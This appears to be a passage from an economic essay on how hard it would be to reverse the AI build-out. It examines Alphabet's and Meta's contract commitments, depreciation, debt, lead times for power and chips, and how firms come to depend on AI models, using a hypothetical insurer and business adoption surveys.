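At the end of September 2025, Alphabet had $93.7 billion of purchase commitments and $42.6 billion of leases that had not started, a total of $136.3 billion (Alphabet, 2025). A year later, the total was $1,054.9 billion.

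Increase = 1,054.9 ÷ 136.3 = 7.74 times

Doubling time = 12 months × ln 2 ÷ ln 7.74 = 4.1 months

A third reading, from June 2026, shows that this average hides a sharp slowdown. Alphabet then had $811.0 billion of purchase commitments and $85.2 billion of unstarted leases, a total of $896.2 billion. This total had been doubling every 3.3 months since September 2025, but between June and September 2026 it grew by 18 percent, a doubling time of nearly 13 months. Alphabet still added $159 billion in those three months, more than its total in September 2025.

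Some of the increase may come from a change in what Alphabet counts. In 2025 it included open purchase orders and, for certain agreements, only the part it could not cancel or the minimum cancellation fee. It did not repeat that description in June 2026, and by September it was using the maximum contractual amounts for multi-year contracts. If Alphabet could leave a $10 billion agreement for $1 billion, counting the full price instead of the fee would add $9 billion to the total without any new promise. But this change probably explains only a small part of the $919 billion increase. To explain more, Alphabet would have needed hundreds of billions of dollars of cancellable agreements in 2025, when it was spending less than $100 billion a year on property and equipment.

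Alphabet also grew during the year. Its capital spending was $24.0 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $96.0 billion and $205.6 billion at yearly rates. Dividing its commitments by these rates gives the years of spending promised:

September 2025: 136.3 ÷ 96.0 = 1.4 years

September 2026: 1,054.9 ÷ 205.6 = 5.1 years

Using the midpoint of Alphabet's own capital spending forecast for 2026, $200 billion, would give 5.3 years. Capital spending roughly doubled, while the number of years promised rose 3.6 times, so most of the growth in commitments came from committing further ahead. The commitments include running costs, such as rent, energy and content, and some components for products that Alphabet sells, so the result doesn't mean that Alphabet has settled all its capital spending until 2031.

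The due dates show the same shift. Alphabet reports how much of its purchase commitments is due within 12 months, but doesn't report this for its lease commitments.

Due after 12 months, September 2025: 93.7 − 72.5 = $21.2 billion, or 23 percent

Due after 12 months, September 2026: 924.4 − 213.4 = $711.0 billion, or 77 percent

In 2025 the commitments were mostly orders for the coming year. By 2026, 77 percent of the money was due more than a year ahead. That figure is an upper limit on the share still locked in after one year, because Alphabet may be able to cancel some contracts cheaply, but it is probably not far above the true share. Contracts with more than a year to run make up $802.1 billion of the total, and the rest is mainly open purchase orders, which companies normally expect to pay soon.

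### Meta's contracts after 2027

Meta's figures come closer to showing the share of money that is locked in, because Meta counts only contracts it cannot cancel. These total $454.52 billion, of which Meta must pay $45.85 billion in the last three months of 2026 and $121.41 billion in 2027.

Due after 2027 = 454.52 − 45.85 − 121.41 = $287.26 billion, or 63 percent

If Meta discovered at the end of 2027 that it had ordered far too much computing, it would still owe $287 billion under contracts it had signed by September 2026, plus rent. If nearly all the rent on leases that have not yet started also falls due after 2027, close to 80 percent of Meta's combined contract and lease commitments are due after that year. Amazon is less committed over the long term, at least for property and equipment, where 51 percent of its $159.6 billion in commitments is due after 2027.

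Meta's commitments nearly doubled in six months, to $420.6 billion. In the note on *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026) in its March filing, Meta listed $237.7 billion of non-cancellable contracts and $182.9 billion of leases that had not yet started.

Companies can sometimes buy capacity on easier terms. In one contract, Meta has agreed to take up to $14.7 billion of cloud capacity over five years, but the commitment shrinks if the supplier sells the capacity to someone else. This makes it easier for Meta to change course if other customers want the capacity, but gives it little protection if demand falls everywhere.

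### What the companies could get back

A cost is sunk once someone has paid it and cannot recover it. Promised payments aren't sunk yet, but a company that cannot cancel them is in much the same position, except that it will receive something for its money. If it no longer needs the equipment, its loss depends on what the equipment is still worth.

Depreciation spreads the cost of equipment over the years its owner expects to use it. According to Fitzgerald, Alphabet put about 65 percent of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure into servers and network equipment, which it generally expects to use for six years. The other 35 percent went into data centres, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years.

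The six-year figure is an estimate, and reported profits depend heavily on it. At a 65 percent share, Alphabet bought roughly $33 billion of servers and network equipment in that quarter. Spreading that cost over six years reduces its profit by $5.5 billion a year. If the equipment is useful for only four years, the reduction is about $8.3 billion a year.

Depreciation begins only when equipment is ready for use, so profits do not yet reflect much of the construction. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $145.3 billion of assets not yet in service, up from $78.6 billion nine months earlier. If these divide between servers and buildings in the same proportions, and the buildings last 20 years on average, they will add about $18 billion a year to depreciation, which is now about $29 billion a year.

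If demand is lower than expected, a company may have to cut the recorded value of its equipment all at once, which accountants call a write-down. The company spends no cash on a write-down, because it has already paid for the equipment, but shareholders learn that they are unlikely to earn the money back. Stanciuc reports a warning from the research firm Gartner that much of the spending on AI data centres may never pay off.

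A chip's useful life is a poor guide to its resale value. A three-year-old chip that works perfectly may still sell for very little if newer ones do the same job with less electricity. Resale value also depends on the number of possible buyers. Google designs some of its own AI chips, called TPUs, and has begun supplying them to customers, but fewer companies have software ready for them than for standard chips. Alphabet warns investors that it may have "excess capacity that we cannot easily redeploy" if partners fail to meet their obligations or the industry runs into difficulty.

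Halls and power connections should keep their value better than chips because they outlast several generations of them. An owner could fill a hall with ordinary cloud servers, or sell the site to a factory that needs a large electricity supply. Either is easier near a city than on a remote site chosen for its cheap power. Even another AI company may not find the hall ideal. btw.media notes that Meta has to fit new servers, with different power densities and heat output, into buildings it contracted for years earlier.

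Cancellation fees may matter more than either. Alphabet describes the fees in its energy contracts as "substantive" but does not give amounts. The terms of its supply agreements matter even more because those agreements are so large. If suppliers released Alphabet from a sixth of its multi-year contracts, it would save as much as it would by cancelling every unstarted lease without a fee. Any estimate of its reversal cost made without those terms could be wrong by hundreds of billions of dollars.

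### Chips compared with reactors

Chips have short lives, which is a good reason to think that AI is easier to correct than nuclear power. The table shows how $100 spent on a data centre and $100 spent on a reactor lose value over time. It splits the data centre spending between servers and buildings in the same proportion as Alphabet does, and assumes that servers lose their value evenly over six years, buildings over 20 and the reactor over 40.

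| Years since purchase | Servers, value left | Buildings, value left | Data centre total | Reactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | 35 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 32.5 | 29.8 | 62.3 | 92.5 |
| 6 | 0 | 24.5 | 24.5 | 85 |
| 10 | 0 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 75 |

An owner who stops running AI after six years would abandon about a quarter of the original investment in the data centre, but 85 percent of the investment in the reactor. The owner of a data centre also decides every few years whether to buy new servers and can learn from experience each time, whereas a utility makes most of its decision about a reactor once, before the reactor produces any electricity.

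The usual reply is that the contracts around the chips are long, even if the chips themselves are short-lived. Alphabet's energy contracts run as late as 2054, and some of Meta's leases last 30 years. A company that must pay for a hall and its electricity anyway has a strong reason to keep filling the hall with new chips. This applies more to Meta than to Alphabet because leases are a much larger part of Meta's total. Even for Meta, the yearly amount is manageable. If its unstarted leases averaged 20 years, the rent would be about $18 billion a year, roughly an eighth of what it plans to spend on property and equipment in 2026.

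Supply agreements seem to raise a more serious objection. Short-lived chips keep a company flexible only if it can choose not to replace them, and Alphabet has already agreed to buy many of the replacements. Its supply agreements run through 2032, around when servers installed in 2026 will reach the end of their expected lives.

Cancelling the same agreements would cost society less than it would cost the buyers. Suppliers have not yet made most of the chips that Alphabet has promised to buy, so if it cancelled, people could use the labour, materials and electricity for something else. Society would lose mainly what the suppliers had spent on factories and equipment to meet the orders. In the earlier example of an invented company, by contrast, getting out cost society more than it cost the company. A trillion dollars of promises is therefore a better measure of how many contracts companies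 would have to renegotiate than of how much they have irreversibly built.

AI data centres still look easier to abandon than a fleet of reactors, but companies are narrowing that difference by ordering chips many years ahead.

### Debt and negative cash flow

Until recently, the largest technology companies could pay for data centres from the cash their businesses produced. Free cash flow is the part of that cash left after capital spending. Fitzgerald calculates that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft had a combined free cash flow of $62.4 billion in the year to September 2026, down 70 percent from $209.1 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each had negative free cash flow.

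*Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's capital spending that quarter was 121 percent of the cash from its operations. Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of stock and borrowed $28.7 billion by issuing notes. In June it had already raised $49.5 billion by selling ordinary and preferred shares. Its long-term debt was $98.2 billion at the end of that month, compared with $23.6 billion of notes the previous September. Some of the new notes fall due in 2066, long after today's servers will have worn out.

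Alphabet also has to pay $213.4 billion of its purchase commitments within 12 months, while its operations were producing cash at a rate of about $170 billion a year in the third quarter. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Alphabet deducts energy and content costs before it reports cash from operations. Still, unless that cash grows quickly, Alphabet will probably need to raise more money from investors or spend its savings.

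Debt can make a mistake harder or easier to correct. A company that owes interest needs income from its data centres, so it has more reason to keep them running and to oppose rules that would close them. Alphabet tells investors that its debts, leases and guarantees could reduce its "financial and business flexibility". But a company that depends on lenders has to persuade them again whenever it needs more money, and if they lose confidence, they can stop an expansion that managers would have continued with the company's own cash. Lenders respond to the risk of not being repaid, though, and a data centre can earn enough to repay its loans while harming people outside the deal.

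### Who would bear the loss

Shareholders would lose first if demand for AI failed, and they already bear some of the cost of expansion. Meta (2026) reported that its revenue rose by 26 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026 while its costs rose by 68 percent, so its operating income fell by 37 percent to $13.0 billion. Meta also plans a new class of non-voting shares to help pay for infrastructure, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Meta готується витратити рекордні $825 млрд на інфраструктуру штучного інтелекту* (2026). Buyers would share in any losses without a vote on the spending.

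Developers borrow to build data centres and repay the loans from their tenants' rent, so lenders' risk depends on who has promised to pay that rent. Many tenants that want AI capacity are young companies that have no credit rating or are losing money. *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (Sean, 2026) describes how Alphabet guarantees the rent so that a developer can borrow on Alphabet's credit. These guarantees, called backstops, rose from $16.9 billion at the end of 2025 to $48.0 billion nine months later. Alphabet had promised another $27.7 billion, and had guaranteed $22.8 billion more, mainly for power equipment. Alphabet's $1,054.9 billion of commitments excludes all these amounts, because Alphabet pays them only if someone else fails to.

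If a tenant defaults, Alphabet can use the hall itself, sublet it or, under some conditions, pay to end the guarantee. These options limit Alphabet's loss, but the hall would probably still be used for the same work, as with the lease transfer described earlier.

In some of these arrangements, one failure could cause several losses. Alphabet owns a minority stake in Crux AI, a computing venture with the investment firm Blackstone, and has set aside $10.0 billion of its future guarantees for it. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Crux AI also has a $16.8 billion contract to buy from Alphabet. If Crux AI failed after Alphabet had signed the guarantees, Alphabet could lose a customer and part of its investment, and have to pay Crux AI's rent.

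Suppliers with fixed contracts have some protection as long as the buyer can pay. They face more risk if they build factories that will still need orders after those contracts end. Their own suppliers may have no long-term contracts and could lose business as soon as a chipmaker cuts production.

Other electricity customers may have to pay when a utility builds for a data centre that closes early. Suppose a utility spends $400 million on a power line and a substation and plans to recover the cost at $10 million a year for 40 years. A data centre contracts to pay that amount for 15 years and then leaves. Ignoring interest, the utility has recovered $150 million. It must find another customer for the line or ask its regulator to divide the remaining $250 million between customers and investors, as regulators did with the cost of the cancelled American reactors.

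A longer take-or-pay contract would protect those customers by making the data centre's owner pay more of the cost, but it would also make closing the data centre more expensive. Regulators who want to protect households from a failed AI boom may therefore have to give AI companies another reason to keep their data centres open.

### The "too big to fail" argument

The phrase "too big to fail" comes from banking, where it describes a bank whose collapse would damage so many other businesses that the government is likely to rescue it. Lenders who expect a rescue charge the bank less interest and worry less about its risks, which lets it grow even larger. The argument about AI is that lenders, suppliers, landlords and utilities now depend so heavily on a few companies that governments could not let them fail, and so could not impose any correction that might make them fail.

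Alphabet and Meta seem unlikely to need a rescue. Alphabet made a $26.2 billion profit in the quarter when its free cash flow turned negative, and it could stop signing new contracts long before it ran out of money. Its lenders have to wait for their notes to fall due, in some cases for decades, whereas a bank's depositors can withdraw their money within days. If an AI company did fail, a buyer could run its chips and buildings, so the computing could survive even if shareholders and lenders lost a great deal. Younger companies that borrow heavily to build or rent data centres are more likely to fail, but each is smaller.

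The argument is more convincing as a claim about politics. A government that wanted to close or idle many data centres would meet opposition from everyone expecting payment under these contracts, even if no company needed a rescue. Officials might then choose a weaker rule, or delay a strong one until more of the payments had been made. That delay could last past 2027, since 63 percent of the money in Meta's contracts falls due after that year.

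Guarantees could also make the financial version of the argument more accurate. Losses from one weak tenant might be small, but a fall in demand would probably hit many tenants at once, and Alphabet would have to pay rent for several of them while its own income was falling. Its signed guarantees of other companies' rent nearly tripled in nine months to $48.0 billion, which is still less than its profit over two quarters.

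## How long it takes to change plans for chips, power and buildings

A large AI data centre in the United States takes about 24 months from project approval to its first running chips, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of where companies build. The study's figures are 22 months for the United Arab Emirates and two to three years for most other countries. That is fast for something so expensive. Britain took 18 years to finish the Dungeness B nuclear power station. But Collingridge's lead time starts earlier than approval, with the decision to build, and some equipment can now take more than 24 months to arrive.

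### From decision to first training run

An AI campus is a group of data centre buildings that share a site and a power supply. To build one, a company first needs land, permits and either a grid connection or its own power plant. Both kinds of supply need transformers, which change the voltage, and an on-site plant usually needs gas turbines as well. Builders then construct the data centres and install the cooling. The chips come last, and the company can start training a model once enough of them work together.

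Most of the durations below come from *Data centers and AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026), a news summary of the *World Energy Outlook* that the International Energy Agency (IEA) published in November 2026. These durations are only a rough guide because the summary does not always separate the IEA's figures from other people's. The turbine figure comes from the energy analyst Amory Lovins (Lovins, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*), and the memory figure comes from the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

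| Step or input | Time it takes now |
|---|---|
| Building a data centre | 2–3 years |
| New high-voltage line or substation | about twice as long |
| Power transformer | 2–4 years, and up to 5 for the highest class (formerly 6–12 months) |
| Gas turbine | sold out for 6 years or more in May 2025 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | shortage until at least the end of 2027 |
| Grid expansion plan | 10–15 years |

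An IEA presentation, *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), gives a similar picture, charting bottlenecks in turbines, transformers, grid connections, power lines, memory and chip packaging on a scale that runs to six years.

If transformers take two to four years to arrive, a campus can open 24 months after approval only if someone ordered them early or the site already had them. Companies order early so that waiting for a permit doesn't delay the transformers. Suppose a permit takes 6 months, construction takes another 24, and transformers take 36 months to arrive and 3 to install. If the company orders the transformers on the day it decides to build, the campus opens after 39 months. If it waits for the permit, the campus opens after 45.

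Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a six-month delay costs the owner of a 100-megawatt data centre $353 million over its lifetime. If the cost rises in proportion to size, the same delay would cost the owner of a 500-megawatt campus about $1.8 billion. If the company stands to lose only a $50 million deposit on the transformers, ordering them early makes sense even if its chance of getting the permit is as low as 3 percent. The estimate comes from a financial model with many debatable assumptions, but if the true cost of delay were a tenth as large, a 22 percent chance would still be enough.

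### When stopping no longer saves much

The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* puts the cost of an advanced AI data centre at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, including the computers. A 500-megawatt campus would therefore cost $20–25 billion. The table uses the $20 billion figure and assumes that servers and network equipment make up 65 percent of it, as in Alphabet's recent spending. The other amounts are invented. Each row shows what the company would have paid or still owe if it stopped at that stage, before any resale.

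| Stage at which the company stops | If it can still cancel the chips, $ billion | If it cannot, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| It has its permits | 0.3 | 13.3 |
| The buildings are half finished | 3.5 | 16.5 |
| The buildings are finished but empty | 7 | 20 |
| The chips are installed | 20 | 20 |

A company that can cancel its chip order keeps most of its freedom to stop until just before the chips arrive. Even after the buildings are finished, it can still avoid 65 percent of the cost by cancelling. After delivery, stopping saves only running costs and the price of later replacements. A company that signs a binding chip contract at the start loses most of that freedom before construction begins.

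Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect binding contracts to become a bigger problem as companies make longer agreements with chip designers or produce their own chips. Suppliers may then deliver on fixed dates, and chips could sit in warehouses waiting for power. Alphabet's supply agreements run through 2032, which suggests that the move to longer agreements has already begun. A company with several campuses could send a cancelled site's chips to another campus, so cancelling one site would cost it less than the table suggests. This would not work if the company cut back everywhere at once.

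### Blocks of hundreds of megawatts

Morales (2026) reports in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* that the IEA counted 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts, or about 540 megawatts each. The average cancelled American reactor was about twice that size, but an AI factory costs far more. The IEA estimates that an advanced AI data centre costs five to ten times as much per kilowatt as a nuclear plant, and the rough costs in the table are based on that estimate.

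| | Average AI factory | Average cancelled US reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical capacity | 540 megawatts (used) | 1,100 megawatts (produced) |
| Rough cost at today's prices | $22–27 billion | $4–11 billion |
| Usable before completion | yes, hall by hall | no |

The last row matters most for correction. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, received its first chips in June 2025. By December it was running about 100,000 of them, with more than 200 megawatts of computing capacity, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. That is roughly two kilowatts per chip, so a company can add or leave out computing in very small steps. It can also build one hall and see whether customers want the capacity before deciding on the next.

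The power supply is harder to divide. Engineers must choose the size of a substation or transmission line before most of the halls are built, and the IEA notes that data centres often start with larger grid connections than they need. If the company then cancels half of the halls, the utility is left with a half-used line.

Training frontier models also requires a data center of a minimum size. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe 100 megawatts as large but no longer big enough. A company that builds only the first 100 megawatts of a 500-megawatt campus could still run models there, but could train the largest ones only by linking several sites. A government worried mainly about frontier training could therefore allow the first phase and withhold permission for the rest.

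Pausing is cheaper before the chips arrive. In the Carnegie model, a one-year delay costs the owner of a 100-megawatt site $543 million, or about 5.5 percent of the site's lifetime value. If a company pauses later, its installed chips keep losing value while earning nothing. The $20 billion campus described above has $13 billion of equipment with a six-year life, so it loses about $2.2 billion in equipment value a year.

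An owner could convert an AI campus to other computing, but ordinary servers would leave much of the cooling and wiring unused because the halls are designed for denser equipment. The IEA reports that the power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025 and expects another fourfold increase by 2027. Kauf found that only two of the 21 large AI sites under construction in the United States in mid-2026 were more than 65 kilometres from a city of 100,000 people or more, so other customers may be able to use most of the sites' power connections.

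AI companies are also starting to depend on the lead times of nuclear reactors. O'Sullivan reports that Google has contracted for 500 megawatts from small reactors by 2035. A server installed in 2026 will probably reach the end of its expected life before then.

### Build times and the speed of AI

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by "time horizon". This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model can complete half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, mostly on software tasks. For a 24-month build, this gives

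Doublings during construction = 24 ÷ 3.6 = 6.7

Increase in time horizon = 2^6.7 = about 100 times

Public models can now complete tasks that take a person up to 27 hours. If the trend continued, by the time a campus approved today opened, models could complete tasks that take a person about 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work. The people who approve a campus therefore have to plan for models that nobody has tested and uses that may not yet exist.

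The factor of 100 depends heavily on the doubling time. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months, which would give a 64-fold increase over 24 months. Over the five years that a new power line might take, a doubling every 3.6 months would multiply the time horizon by more than 100,000, but that is too long an extrapolation to be a useful forecast.

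A time horizon 100 times as long also does not make a model 100 times as useful or dangerous. The measure works best where a computer can check the answer. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A company might therefore build a campus for work that models turn out to do badly, even if the time horizon grows as expected.

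The comparison also doesn't mean that a campus will be obsolete when it opens. The company can load a new model without rebuilding anything, and it can choose its chips late unless it has already contracted for them. Progress in AI also depends partly on new clusters, so a long shortage of power or memory might slow the doubling.

Build time is different from response time, because an operator can switch off a faulty model without waiting for a new building. The 24-month build time matters if society has built too little computing, or built it in the wrong place, and needs a replacement. It also matters if society has started building too much, because companies may keep building for two years based on outdated forecasts.

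### What delay does to decisions

Long queues encourage companies to commit earlier. A developer that expects to wait years for a grid connection has good reason to apply in several places before choosing a site. Its applications lengthen the queue, so other developers apply earlier too. More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects, including wind and solar farms, batteries and data centres, are waiting for connections worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*.

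Much of this demand may not be real. *Powering the Data Center Boom* (BloombergNEF, 2026) reports that one Ohio utility's pipeline fell from more than 30 gigawatts to 13 after it introduced a tariff that made large customers commit money. If the utility had built for all 30, it would have had a strong reason to find users for the other 17, which is an example of Collingridge's hedging circle. The tariff reduces the risk of overbuilding, but it also gives the remaining customers more to lose if they change their minds.

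Shortages can also leave time to reconsider plans. Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending forecast because deliveries were late, but the cut was only 3 percent and did not mean that it needed less computing. Fitzgerald reports that early guidance from the big technology companies points to higher spending in 2027.

The European Union has kept more freedom to change its plans. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in its planned AI "gigafactories". Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that construction had not begun more than a year after the programme's announcement. The EU could therefore redesign or abandon the programme cheaply, but it has gone without whatever the gigafactories would have produced.

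Waiting has option value for a company only if the company can still act on what it learns. If its electrical transformers are late but it must take the chips anyway, it bears the cost of the delay and gains little freedom to change its plans.

Bottlenecks seem to be slowing the build-out as a whole. Earlier in 2026, the IEA projected that data centres' electricity use would rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030. This was close to its projection a year before, even though it expected the largest technology companies to raise capital spending by 75 percent in 2026. It said bottlenecks had made faster growth less likely in the near term. By November, it was projecting roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours for 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

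Governments that want more data centres can shorten the wait. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend faster reviews for projects that meet certain conditions, such as using clean energy. By Collingridge's reasoning, shorter lead times should make decisions easier to correct, but only if builders use the time saved to decide later. Judging by the Carnegie estimates, companies would open sooner instead, because every month of delay is so expensive.

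### Power plants that outlast the chips

Fossil-fuel power stations have typically run for more than 30 years before closing, so one built for an AI campus could outlast five or six generations of chips.

Because grid connections are slow, many American developers plan to build gas plants on their own sites. The IEA estimates that a reliable on-site supply needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the data centre uses, or 650 to 850 megawatts for a 500-megawatt campus. It also doubts that building on-site plants is always faster, since turbines are scarce too.

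Developers intend many of these plants to run only until the grid connection is ready, but BloombergNEF warns that keeping them running may then be profitable. A plant that supplies 500 megawatts all year and emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour produces about 1.75 million tonnes a year, which adds up to about 9 million tonnes over five years or 61 million over 35. An observer using commitment accounts would have to decide which lifetime to assume.

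Developers will probably not build all of these plants. Kauf puts the American pipeline at 47 gigawatts, but the IEA's satellite tracking shows that only about a fifth of the projects have begun clearing land or building. The agency expects on-site gas to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2030, mostly in the United States. BloombergNEF estimates that the announced plants would add emissions equal to 10 percent of the American power sector's 2025 total if developers built and operated them all.

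Utilities have overbuilt for computing before. In 1999 the American coal industry claimed that information technology would need half the country's electricity by 2020. The forecast was badly wrong, and Lovins, an advocate of energy efficiency and renewable power, says that companies built hundreds of unneeded power plants in response to it. In May 2025 he warned that AI could lead to overbuilding again, and he saw little sign of AI in national electricity demand at the time. The IEA has since reported that electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by 50 percent in 2025.

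His warning is more persuasive for some regions than for a whole country. O'Sullivan reports that in several major markets, the announced data centres would need more power than the local system supplies at its peak. A utility that built for all of them would depend on a few customers. If those customers left, local homes and factories could use some of the new plants and lines, but perhaps not enough of them.

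Lovins proposes that regulators make developers guarantee their electricity payments with bonds or insurance, which would protect other customers. Insurance would also help with measurement, because an insurer has to estimate how likely a data centre is to close early or fail to pay. If it published its premiums, outsiders could use them to gauge that risk.

### Flexible demand

Utilities can avoid some of this construction if data centres agree to use less power when supplies are short. An ordinary "firm" connection entitles a customer to its full supply at almost any time, so the utility has to build enough capacity for the busiest hour of the year. With a non-firm connection, the grid operator can reduce the supply under agreed conditions.

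A grid might be able to supply 10,000 megawatts and have demand below 9,400 for all but 50 hours a year, when it reaches 9,800. A new 500-megawatt campus with a firm connection would raise the peak to 10,300, so the utility would need another 300 megawatts of capacity. With a non-firm connection, the campus could cut its use by 300 megawatts during those 50 hours instead. It would give up about 15,000 megawatt-hours a year, or 0.3 percent of what it would otherwise use, and the utility would not need to build anything for it.

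The campus could postpone some of its work, move it to another site or run on batteries. The IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 gigawatts of battery storage by 2030. They need some of this storage anyway, because AI servers' power draw can swing by more than half of their rated capacity within a second.

The IEA estimates that flexible connections and equipment that lets existing lines carry more power could make room for up to 1,600 of the 2,500 gigawatts in the queues. That figure includes wind farms, solar farms and batteries as well as data centres. Connecting them sooner would speed up the growth of AI and leave less time to reconsider it, but utilities would build fewer long-lived plants and lines for customers who might leave. BloombergNEF finds that most policies for faster connections, including non-firm ones, are too new for anyone to know how much they shorten the wait.

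## How firms come to depend on AI models

A firm that rents access to an AI model can often cancel within weeks, but the model's work gets harder to replace as the firm reorganizes around it. A hypothetical insurer that settles 300,000 claims a year shows how this can happen.

### From occasional use to redesigned work

At first, a few of the insurer's 150 claims handlers use a chatbot to draft letters and summarise medical reports. If the supplier withdraws the model, they lose some saved prompts, but they can switch to another chatbot the same afternoon or go back to writing the letters themselves.

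The insurer then builds a model into its claims software. When a claim arrives, the software sends the text to the model and gets back a summary, a category and an estimated cost. Another model might write dates differently or interpret a vague description more strictly, so to change models the insurer has to adjust the prompts and test the results on old claims with known outcomes. It also needs a new contract and has to check how the new supplier handles medical data.

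Next, the insurer uses agents, which are models that carry out a series of steps by operating other software. An agent looks up the customer's policy, requests missing documents and pays small claims. To replace it, engineers have to connect the new agent to the policy database, the email system and the payment system, and decide what it may do without approval. Managers also have to learn what mistakes the new agent makes, because they designed their checks to catch the old one's.

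Finally, the insurer redesigns the work. It cuts its handlers from 150 to 50, and those who remain deal only with disputes and claims the agent refers to them. New recruits never learn to settle an ordinary claim from start to finish. Customers get used to being paid the same day. If the insurer lost AI now, it would have to hire and train handlers as well as replace the software.

A firm can skip some of these stages. A new insurer might start with AI agents and never employ anyone who can do the work without them.

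### What it would cost the insurer to switch

The table compares three changes the insurer could make. It could switch to another supplier's model, stop using AI while it still employs all 150 handlers, or stop using AI after it has cut them to 50. All the amounts are invented.

| One-off cost, $ thousand | New supplier | No AI, 150 handlers | No AI, 50 handlers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 60 | 0 | 0 |
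| Tests on old claims | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| Data links and permissions | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Running both models for two months | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaving the old contract | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Legal and security checks | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| Claims software that works without AI | 0 | 600 | 600 |
| Retraining present staff | 40 | 250 | 250 |
| Hiring and training 100 handlers | 0 | 0 | 3,000 |
| Contractors until they are ready | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
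| Total | 900 | 1,000 | 6,000 |

The tests cost $75,000 because handlers have to check the new model's answers on 3,000 old claims, at half an hour per claim and $50 an hour. Model fees are $1.8 million a year, so paying for a second model for two months costs $300,000.

While the insurer still has all its handlers, giving up AI costs only slightly more than changing supplier. After it has cut their number to 50, giving up AI costs six times as much, while changing supplier still costs $900,000. Most of the increase comes from losing trained people. The insurer might also need a year to hire and train 100 handlers, but only three months to change supplier.

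Working without AI would also cost the insurer $5.2 million more each year. The extra handlers, at $70,000 each, would cost $7 million, and the insurer would save $1.8 million in model fees. The insurer used to pay those salaries, so this is the loss of a benefit rather than a cost of switching. But managers will count it when they decide whether a fault in the model is bad enough to justify going back.

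The $6 million figure also depends on the insurer finding 100 people to hire. If a fault forced every insurer to give up AI in the same year, they would all compete for handlers, and wages and waiting times would rise. As with resale prices for chips, a figure based on one firm giving up AI is therefore too low for an industry-wide correction.

### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau surveys 200,000 businesses every two weeks, and each business takes part once every 12 weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). In September 2023, 3.7 percent of businesses had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). By late 2025, the share was about 10 percent. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, and the share rose to about 18 percent. Much of that increase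 came from the new question, so the figures from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

Because of an executive order, the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI since 19 October 2026. This may cause another break in the data, but Willison points out that the survey still includes an explanation of what the term replaced, so the effect may be small.

*Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, from the consultancy Kent Applied, reports that the share of US businesses using AI rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026. Both figures use the broader question and predate the change of name. At that rate, the share doubles in about 21 months. It cannot keep doubling for long because it cannot exceed 100 percent, but the doubling time can be compared with that of other measures, such as Alphabet's spending commitments, which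 doubled about every four months over a similar period.

Large firms use AI more than small ones. Willison's chart, which averages six surveys, shows 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees using it in October 2026, up from around 30 percent early in the year. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18 percent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees. Use also differs by industry. In May 2026 it was 39.7 percent in the information sector, 33.9 percent in finance and insurance and around 14 percent in retail, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

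Eurostat found that 20 percent of EU businesses with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up 6.5 percentage points in a year, according to *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* in The Brussels Times. That growth rate gives a doubling time of about 21 months. National shares ranged from 5.2 percent in Romania to 42 percent in Denmark.

Britain's Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade interviewed 3,503 businesses by telephone between January and April for its *AI adoption survey 2026*. AI use had doubled in a year, from 16 to 32 percent, according to Ingham (2026) in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*.

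Other ways of counting give much higher figures. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census survey with two of them. Ramp, a business payments company, counts a firm as an adopter if it pays for any AI product during the month. The consulting firm McKinsey asks people whether their organisation regularly uses AI, and over a third of its respondents work for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

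| Measure | Period | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, any business function | early October 2026 | 24.6% |
| Eurostat, firms with ten or more staff | 2025 | 20% |
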